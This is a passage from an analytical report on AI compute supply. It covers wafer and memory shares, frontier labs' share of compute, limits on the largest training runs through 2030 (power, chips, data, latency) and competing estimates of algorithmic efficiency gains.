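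The table applies that growth to AI's share of processor wafers in 2025, which was 12 percent, and to its share of memory capacity in 2026, which IDC estimates at half. This assumes that AI's need for memory grows as fast as its need for processor wafers.

| Year | AI's share of leading-edge processor wafers | AI's share of memory capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | – |
| 2026 | 17% | 50% |
| 2027 | 23% | 69% |
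| 2028 | 32% | 95% |
| 2029 | 44% | more than 100% |
| 2030 | 60% | more than 100% |

AI companies are unlikely to get all of either supply, because people would pay a lot for a phone rather than go without one. IDC already expects the average smartphone price to rise 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. So memory could stop being an easy source of growth in 2027 or 2028.

Processor wafers should last longer, but the table may overstate the spare capacity. According to the notes on Patel's interview, NVIDIA has secured more than 70 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity by 2027. That process supplied about 41 percent of leading-edge wafers at the end of 2025. If the process keeps that share, NVIDIA alone would use about 29 percent of leading-edge wafers in 2027, compared with the table's 23 percent for all AI chips. The spare capacity could then run out a year or more earlier than the table implies.

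Once AI's share stops rising, its wafer supply can grow only as fast as total output:

1.25 × 1.45 ≈ 1.8

Sales of AI computing power would then grow about 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and double every 14 months. A memory shortage could slow growth to this rate even while processor wafers were available. Designers could reduce the effect with chips that need less memory per operation, though recent generations have carried more memory.

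### Is growth already slowing?

Growth has slowed a great deal since 2023, when it was about sixfold as companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because NVIDIA had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

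The world's total stock of AI computing power shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but its newer estimate for the latest year is 2.6-fold.

Google's TPUs show how fast the supply of a single product can grow. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose about 65 percent, to roughly 800,000, and the average chip became about 20 percent more powerful. Broadcom, which helps Google develop and supply the TPUs, had $16.7 billion in AI chip revenue in its third quarter, 221 percent more than a year earlier. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that the company thinks this revenue could double again in 2027.

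Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth in a year, which no part of the supply chain could support. TPUs use the same kinds of memory and packaging as NVIDIA's chips. When those run short, a surge in one company's shipments comes partly from supplies its rivals would have used, so Epoch AI's figure for the whole industry is a better guide to supply.

### How a lab can outgrow the industry

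OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Even with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and many other applications.

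A lab can therefore expand faster than the world's supply by renting a larger share of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI found, and most of them rent out part of theirs. The time this can last is

years = ln(final share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(labs' yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)

In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year and reaches 80 percent in just under five years. The table adds two cases that use the newer estimate that the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year.

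| Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years from 20% to 50% | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.4 | 9.7 |

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, because chips improve and rental prices change. If the two labs' combined compute grows about 3.5-fold a year, it will reach half of the world's supply around the start of 2029.

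Reaching 80 percent would be much harder, since Google and Meta need a lot of compute for their own products. There are already signs of competition for what remains. The hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. The deal increases Anthropic's compute but leaves the three labs' combined share unchanged.

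Once AI labs can no longer take a larger share of the industry's computing power, their growth has to slow to the industry's rate. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to grow fourfold a year would then require AI companies to more than double their capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Without such an increase, and with no more capacity to take from phones and PCs, a lab's compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year, compared with about fourfold for OpenAI in 2025. Compute would still grow for years, because even constant spending on chips keeps adding to the stock.

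### New factories and automation

TSMC is adding 3-nanometer capacity in Taiwan and Arizona, and possibly in Japan. Elon Musk has proposed a much larger chip factory called Terafab. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) counts Terafab and OpenAI's Stargate data centers among infrastructure commitments that exceed any previous industrial buildout. But Stargate increases the demand for chips, and only a factory like Terafab would increase the supply.

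Terafab would also need EUV machines. By Patel's ratio, making enough chips for SpaceX's goal of 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would take about 350 machines, but ASML plans to make only about 260 for all its customers from 2026 through 2028. Until ASML expands further, Terafab could get machines only by outbidding TSMC and the memory makers, which would shift chip production to Terafab but add little to the total supply.

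AI and robots might shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory, though there is little direct evidence of this yet. Suppose a factory takes four years: one for design and permits, one and a half for construction, one for installing machines, and half a year for reaching full production. If AI halved the time for design and permits and robots halved the time for construction, the factory could open 15 months sooner. But its machines would also have to arrive 15 months sooner. ASML, which makes the EUV machines, has a backlog and relies on one company, Zeiss in Germany, for their mirrors.

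Robots are also made in factories, so a construction industry run by robots would need its own buildout before it could speed up chipmaking. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* bases its estimates partly on how long factories take to build and on the supply of parts.

AI could probably help sooner in existing factories, where better control of the process could raise the share of chips that work. Raising that share from 70 to 85 percent, for example, would yield 21 percent more chips from the same wafers, almost as much as a year of growth in the EUV fleet. A gain like this can happen only once or twice, because the share can't exceed 100 percent. Adding robots to these factories would save little time, because machines already move most wafers around a modern chip factory.

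To keep AI computing power growing at its current pace of 2.5-fold a year without taking more capacity from other products, chipmakers would have to expand total wafer output by about 70 percent a year. If the number of EUV lithography machines had to grow at the same rate as wafer output, ASML would have needed to deliver about 190 in 2026, nearly three times its capacity.

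## How large could a training run be by 2030?

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, August 2024) estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The chips and data centers for such a run are on schedule or ahead of it. The largest publicly known training run is behind schedule because labs have used most of their new capacity for other purposes.

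### How four limits become one number

Epoch AI estimated how much of each input a single developer could get by 2030 and converted each amount into FLOP. In the table, an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, and a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word.

| Limit | Available to one developer | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
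| Power at linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | a run of limited length | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A training run has to satisfy every limit at once, so the lowest limit sets its maximum size. Epoch AI drew the inputs at random from estimated ranges and correlated some of them. For instance, power supply tended to grow faster when chip output did. The combined estimate is about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is also the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the range that power would allow for linked sites. Power was therefore the most likely limit, followed by chips.

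Extending the past trend gives the same figure, about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest runs in mid-2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of fourfold annual growth multiplies that by 4,096. Epoch AI in effect found no physical reason for the trend to break before 2030.

The power estimate started from the total capacity of US data centers, about 40 gigawatts. At 15 percent growth a year, capacity would reach 90 gigawatts by 2030, and uses other than AI would need 60. Epoch AI assumed that the largest AI company would get a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80 percent of that, about 8 gigawatts, into one training run.

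To see how much power a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need, Epoch AI scaled up from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The larger run needs 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

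27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI assumed that chip output would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and that performance per chip would rise by 44 percent a year. In the central case, one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take about seven months at 25 percent utilization.

The data limit uses a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, by which a model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so:

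compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video could raise that limit, but nobody knows how much they would help a model reason, so the range for data is the widest of the four. Developers can also have models generate training data, but Epoch AI estimated that this would roughly double the compute a run needs.

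### The latency wall

Training proceeds in steps that have to happen in order. In each step the model processes a batch of tokens, and the software then adjusts the parameters before the next batch begins. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, but beyond a *critical batch size* the extra tokens improve the model very little. Within a step, the data also have to pass through the model's layers one after another, forward and then back. The shortest possible run is therefore:

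time = (tokens ÷ batch size) × layers × delay per layer

Each layer requires eight large multiplications in sequence, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. On NVIDIA's A100, an older chip, each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and the eight chips in a server need another 9.2 microseconds after each one to combine their results. Each layer therefore takes about 110 microseconds, however many chips the developer buys.

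Epoch AI found that the largest model that could finish training in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. It would train on 14 quadrillion tokens in batches of 60 million (GPT-4's rumored maximum), which requires 233 million steps. To finish in nine months, each step would have to take no more than a tenth of a second, which is enough for about 830 layers at 120 microseconds each. The calculation assumes that the number of layers grows with the cube root of the number of parameters.

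A larger model would need more steps and more layers, so the required time grows with the 4/3 power of the number of parameters, while compute grows with the square of that number. The largest possible run therefore grows with the 3/2 power of the time available, and doubling the time or halving the delay raises the limit about 2.8-fold.

Signals also take time to travel between servers in a very large cluster. For 300 million H100s, Epoch AI calculated a delay of about 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The limit is about ten times higher if the critical batch size grows with the model, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjectured in 2024. Both limits are well above 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

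Efficiency starts to fall long before training runs reach the hard limit on their size. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that in a three-month run, moving data between chips starts to reduce utilization significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Better hardware can raise that threshold. For example, Epoch AI's calculation assumed servers with eight closely linked chips, while NVIDIA's newest racks link 72.

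### Training across several sites

Epoch AI thought a single local network was unlikely to supply more than 10 gigawatts to one training run, since that would be close to the projected 2030 combined demand of all data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the US. A developer that can't get enough power in one place can spread a run over several sites on different grids, though the country still has to supply the same total power.

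The method works because sites need to communicate only once per step. Each site processes part of the batch and calculates how the parameters should change. The sites then combine their results and all make the same update.

The distance between sites adds little delay to training. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber connecting sites across the US, and each update requires two trips around the loop. That allows about 240 million updates in a 300-day run, enough to reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP at GPT-4's rumored batch size.

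The volume of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters stored in 8 bits each, one switch handling 51.2 trillion bits per second would need

2 × 16 trillion × 8 bits ÷ 51.2 trillion bits per second = 5 seconds

for every update, which would limit the run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to have links about 80 to 400 times as fast by 2030, by using more switches, better switches and more fiber. That would allow runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and the extra fiber would cost little compared with the chips.

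Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a power-industry research institute, reports that developers have synchronized sites 15 to 50 miles apart. But in June 2026 Epoch AI said that training clusters spanning several campuses were still uncommon and not yet demonstrated at the largest scale. The 45-gigawatt upper estimate therefore relies on a method that nobody is known to have used for a record-size run.

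### The 2025 forecasts

*Scaling Intelligence*, by EPRI with Epoch AI, estimates how much power the largest training run would need if training compute kept growing. Epoch AI puts the figure at 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. The report does not model in detail whether the grid could supply that much.

Power grows more slowly than compute because chips become more efficient and longer runs spread the same energy over more time:

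growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

EPRI assumes that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, while efficiency improves by 33 to 52 percent a year and runs get 10 to 20 percent longer each year. Under those assumptions, the power a run draws grows 2.3-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The largest runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025, up from 22 megawatts for GPT-4, and EPRI expects them to draw 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028.

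Training runs used to get 25 to 50 percent longer each year. That growth has slowed, which is the main reason the forecast for power growth exceeds the historical trend of 2.2-fold a year. The forecast assumes that developers will make up for the slowdown by building larger clusters. If they can't get the chips or the electricity, training compute will grow more slowly.

In *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. It also expected the world's installed AI computing power to grow 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in five years. If both projections hold, the largest run in 2030 would need about 16 times the share of the world's AI chips that the largest run used in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the 2025 share at 2.5 percent, so one developer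 would have to devote about 40 percent of the world's AI chips to a single model, or 20 percent if runs lasted twice as long.

### Sites have grown as fast as the forecasts required

Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. The newer rate comes from only ten data points, several of them for the same sites, and when Epoch AI simulated errors in the data, the results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

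The computing capacity of the largest AI site rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at xAI's Colossus 1 in September 2024 to a projected 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in July 2026. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. By January 2028, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa could have 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana 3.7 million, each more than three times the capacity of Colossus 2.

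Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that power at the largest site has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. Computing capacity has grown faster than power, which implies that the chips at record sites are becoming about 40 percent more efficient a year, in the middle of the range EPRI assumes.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 megawatts in November, counting only the computing equipment. That capacity reaches the low end of the 2024 forecast for a single site more than three years early.

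The 2024 forecast for total power was also too low. It predicted that AI would use about 30 gigawatts across the US by 2030, but the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 already needed that much. If half of them are in the US, the country reached half the 2030 figure within about a year and a half of the forecast. Grid and turbine delays have occurred, but they have not kept the total below what Epoch AI expected.

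### Training runs have not kept up

If the largest training run grew fourfold a year from mid-2024, it would reach about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. In mid-2026, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was still xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was above the trend when xAI released the model in 2025, but it is only about a third of the trend value for the end of 2026.

Hardware doesn't explain the gap. At 25 percent utilization, the 1.1 million H100-equivalents projected for Colossus 2 would reach the trend in about a month. In 100 days, they would perform 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost ten times what Grok 4 used.

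Labs disclose little, so larger runs may exist, but Anthropic, at least, has made frontier models with much less compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP, although a reply in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest ones may have used more. Anthropic's spending on compute rose about ninetyfold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

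Much of the new capacity serves users, and much of the rest goes to experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that labs are using a lot of compute to test training methods before they commit to a long run. They may be doing this because a larger run doesn't guarantee a much better model. According to the article, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used for any other model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A lab that expects its methods to improve soon has good reason to wait to start a very large run.

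### The assumption that has aged worst

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate assumed that a lab would devote 80 percent of its compute to a single training run. Epoch expected a lab in 2030 to need about as much compute to serve its 2029 model as it had used to train that model. If training compute quadruples each year, the 2030 training run would use four times as much compute as serving the 2029 model, or 80 percent of the total. This leaves no compute for experiments, which take most of the research compute at the labs for which figures exist.

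If the leading company controls a third of AI capacity and puts 80 percent of its share into one run, that run uses 26 percent of all AI capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and about half of that served users. A run the size of Grok 4's, lasting 100 days at 25 percent utilization, would occupy about 116,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly a quarter of a percent of the approximately 50 million that manufacturers will have sold by the end of 2026.

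Epoch AI was estimating what a developer could do, and a lab could still choose to concentrate its chips. The table shows how much that choice matters, assuming a 100-day run at 25 percent utilization in early 2030. The low figures assume growth in chip sales slows to 1.8-fold a year from 2027, leaving a world stock of about 390 million H100-equivalents. The high figures assume the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and reaches about 920 million. The power column assumes chips 2.5 times as efficient as Rubin.

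| Share of the world's AI chips in one run | H100-equivalents | Power | Size of run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% (a Grok 4-sized run in late 2026) | 1–2.3 million | 0.2–0.5 GW | 4 × 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ |
| 2.5% (Epoch AI's estimate for 2025) | 10–23 million | 2–5 GW | 4 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ |
| 26% (assumption from 2024) | 100–240 million | 20–48 GW | 4 × 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ |

The two supply scenarios differ by a factor of 2.4, while the share of its compute that a lab puts into one run changes the result a hundredfold. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP still looks feasible. In the high scenario, 2.5 percent of the world's chips could complete it in under seven months, using about 5 gigawatts. However, the largest run will probably be smaller. If labs divide their compute in 2030 as they seem to in 2026, it will be closer to 10²⁸ FLOP.

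A shortage of chips or electricity would therefore have little direct effect on the largest run, because a lab could protect it by running fewer experiments or serving fewer users.

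## How much does algorithmic progress save, and does it depend on compute?

Every year, developers need several times less training compute to reach the same capability. Estimates range from threefold to more than tenfold a year, so algorithms seem to improve faster than the supply of AI chips grows. However, some of the gain appears only in large training runs, and researchers need many chips to find and test new methods.

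### How to measure the saving

The usual approach fixes a level of capability and tracks how much training compute it takes to reach it:

yearly saving = (compute needed at the start ÷ compute needed at the end)^(1/years)

If reaching a given test score took 10²⁵ FLOP in one year and 10²⁴ FLOP two years later, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10) per year. "Algorithmic progress" is a loose name for this saving, because it also includes gains from better training data.

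Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so researchers use a scaling curve, which shows how performance rises with compute for one set of methods. For example, Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The scores of other GPT models show roughly how much compute the older methods would have needed to match it. If they would have needed 1,000 times as much, the compute required would have fallen by a factor of 1,000^(1/5), or about four, each year.

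Epoch AI's result is twofold to fivefold a year, which compounds to between 30-fold and 3,000-fold over five years. The comparison also leaves out the extra compute the newer model uses to work through a problem before it answers, which accounts for part of its advantage.

### The estimates and why they differ

The standard estimate, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, is that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023 because of algorithmic progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) explains that this estimate measures performance by *loss*, a model's error in predicting the next piece of text.

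A newer estimate uses test results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale with the formula

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A further analysis separates the part of this gain that came from more training compute from the part that came from better software. Epoch AI gives the result as a saving of about sixfold a year.

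The highest of the main estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it draws a line through the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach that level. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. In a weighted average of the lines, with weights the author chose by judgment, it falls about 60-fold a year, which means it halves every two months.

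| Estimate | Models | Measure of capability | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss in predicting text | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models up to 2025 | Scale built from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, catching up | Index of several benchmarks | 16- to 60-fold |

Part of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model that has already learned to predict text practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. This can raise capability a great deal while the original text-prediction loss stays the same.

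An estimate of algorithmic progress based on loss misses some gains in capability. In figures that Anthropic published in December 2026, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's capability index, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3. Better methods didn't produce all of the improvement, though, because reinforcement learning also takes compute.

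Progress on loss can also speed up more than progress on capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the research nonprofit METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in previous years. Measures of capability didn't speed up nearly as much.

MIRI's figure is high partly because it measures *catch-up* progress. Reaching a level that another model has already reached is easier than reaching it first, since developers can copy published methods and train on the stronger model's answers. The choice of starting models also affects the figure. If a developer wasted compute on an early model, as many people believe happened with Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the models that catch up with it will seem to have saved more compute than they did.

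All the estimates rest on thin data, because labs rarely disclose training compute and benchmarks quickly become too easy. Epoch AI found published estimates of yearly savings ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and fitting a line to only a few models can produce absurd values such as 30,000-fold. One statistical model assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Developers also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

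Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress, including reinforcement learning and other post-training, reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Physical compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year. If algorithmic progress saved sixfold a year, it would account for about 56 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If it saved tenfold, it would account for about 62 percent.

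### Anthropic's small training runs

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further in his December article. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, which he thinks has made total training compute a poor guide to what a model can do. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is only five times the compute of GPT-4, which is three years older, and a fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4. According to a post in backslashN's thread, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic didn't simply move the compute to a later stage of training.

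Kaplan expects a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, according to 机器之心. His colleague Sam McCandlish thinks progress could even speed up without much larger runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. McCandlish also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Other labs may therefore still need larger runs. Anthropic hasn't published each model's training compute, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the improvement came from algorithms.

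Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need large amounts of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. The size of Anthropic's fleet supports this. At 25 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 23,000 H100s for 100 days. Anthropic had the equivalent of at least 1 million H100s at the end of 2025, so such a run would need little more than 2 percent of them. The company uses far more compute to find good methods and serve users than to train any one of these models. The small runs show that a lab can substitute better methods for a larger final run, but not that it could have found those methods with fewer chips.

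### Savings in running models

Efficiency matters after training too. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

This gap, an additional factor of 1.8 (4.6 ÷ 2.6), reflects better hardware, not better algorithms. The 4.6 comes from chip sales and an index of chips' memory, links and arithmetic, which Li (2026) describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data, so faster memory can help more than faster arithmetic.

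Software improvements also save computation. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, divides large parts of its network into 256 specialized sections called *experts* and sends each token through only 8 of them, plus one that all tokens share. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge while doing a small part of the arithmetic that a conventional model of its size would need. Developers can also use *distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capability with 40 percent fewer parameters.

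Prices reflect better chips, better software and competition between sellers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. If more efficient inference lets a lab with a fixed number of chips serve the same users with half of them, it can use the other half for experiments, unless lower prices attract enough new use to fill them.

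### Advances that need scale

Henry Josephson and his colleagues at XLab call a method *compute-independent* if it helps models of every size and *compute-dependent* if it helps only large ones. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, sped up even the small networks of 2016 and is still in use. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text. It seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but became valuable once models were large enough for memory to be a problem.

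The XLab team tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, roughly a ninth of the original size. They measured each method's *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more compute the model would need to reach the same loss without it. Three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5. Josephson puts the gain from the biggest compute-dependent advances at 10 to 50 or more. The main one is the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models have used since it appeared in 2017. He estimates that such advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the compute that better algorithms have saved.

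The 3.5 comes from the experiments and the higher figures come from the literature, so they aren't directly comparable. The team didn't test the same methods at several sizes. The experiments also excluded reinforcement learning and changes to the training data, which have both driven much of the recent progress.

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful case because American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to advanced chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, a weaker version of the H100. Meta used 30.8 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times as many. Josephson counts DeepSeek's most important methods as compute-dependent because they work best at large scale. But DeepSeek used them with far less compute than the largest American labs had. A lab may therefore need a fairly large cluster, but not the largest, to benefit from such methods.

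### How a few old ideas can look like steady progress

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithms had become ten times as efficient each year, they would have improved about a million-fold between the two models, yet the models have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI discusses two possible explanations, that the gains from a few old ideas have grown and that data has improved.

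The evidence for the growing gains comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older type of language network, with different amounts of compute. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it was 26 times as efficient. A simple curve through those two points is

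gain ≈ 6.3 × (compute ÷ 10¹⁵)^0.42

so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.6. At 10²³ FLOP the formula gives a gain of about 14,000, though nobody has trained an LSTM that large to check.

If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as it has at the frontier, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow by a factor of 4.2^0.42, or about 1.8, each year, even if nobody had invented anything after 2017. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives slightly different figures for the switch to the Transformer, a 6-fold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 28-fold gain at 10¹⁷, which imply growth of about 1.6-fold a year. Either way, an observer would measure steady algorithmic progress that came from buying more chips.

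Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of it comes from the Transformer and from the Chinchilla rule, which in 2022 corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more training text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay that draws on the same paper, describes the earlier division as a mistake the whole field had made, and correcting such a mistake can produce a large gain only once.

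These results depend on a long extrapolation. The experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the paper's total is for a scale 100,000 times larger than the largest experiment. The experiments also left out many recent methods. A reply on the same forum, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists techniques from DeepSeek and the Kimi K2 model that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, including networks divided into experts and a new method for adjusting parameters during training. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but much weaker evidence that little else has mattered.

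Better data is the other explanation. Early developers trained on raw web pages, but developers now filter those pages carefully and add artificial text aimed at the skills they want. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the measured progress comes from better data. The industry's spending fits his argument, since Surge AI, which supplies training data, earned more than $1 billion a year by 2025. Epoch AI also thinks data is a better explanation than scale for why capabilities rose over a year in which training compute hardly grew. However, some studies that try to exclude models that learned from other models or from artificial text still find very fast progress.

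Gains from better training data can also depend on compute that isn't counted. DistilBERT took only 3 percent of the compute that Google had used for the original BERT model, but it learned by imitating BERT, so BERT had to be trained first. Training on text written by a stronger model likewise depends on the compute used to train that model. A developer that is catching up can ignore that compute because the stronger model already exists, but a lab at the frontier has to supply it.

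### What small experiments can find

Even if an advance helps only at large scale, researchers may be able to discover it at small scale. In the LSTM comparison, for example, the Transformer's growing advantage was already visible at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single H100 can do in about a minute. A researcher who saw the gain rise from 6 to 26 would have had good reason to try a larger run. An engineer can also calculate how much memory multi-query attention would save in a large model without training one.

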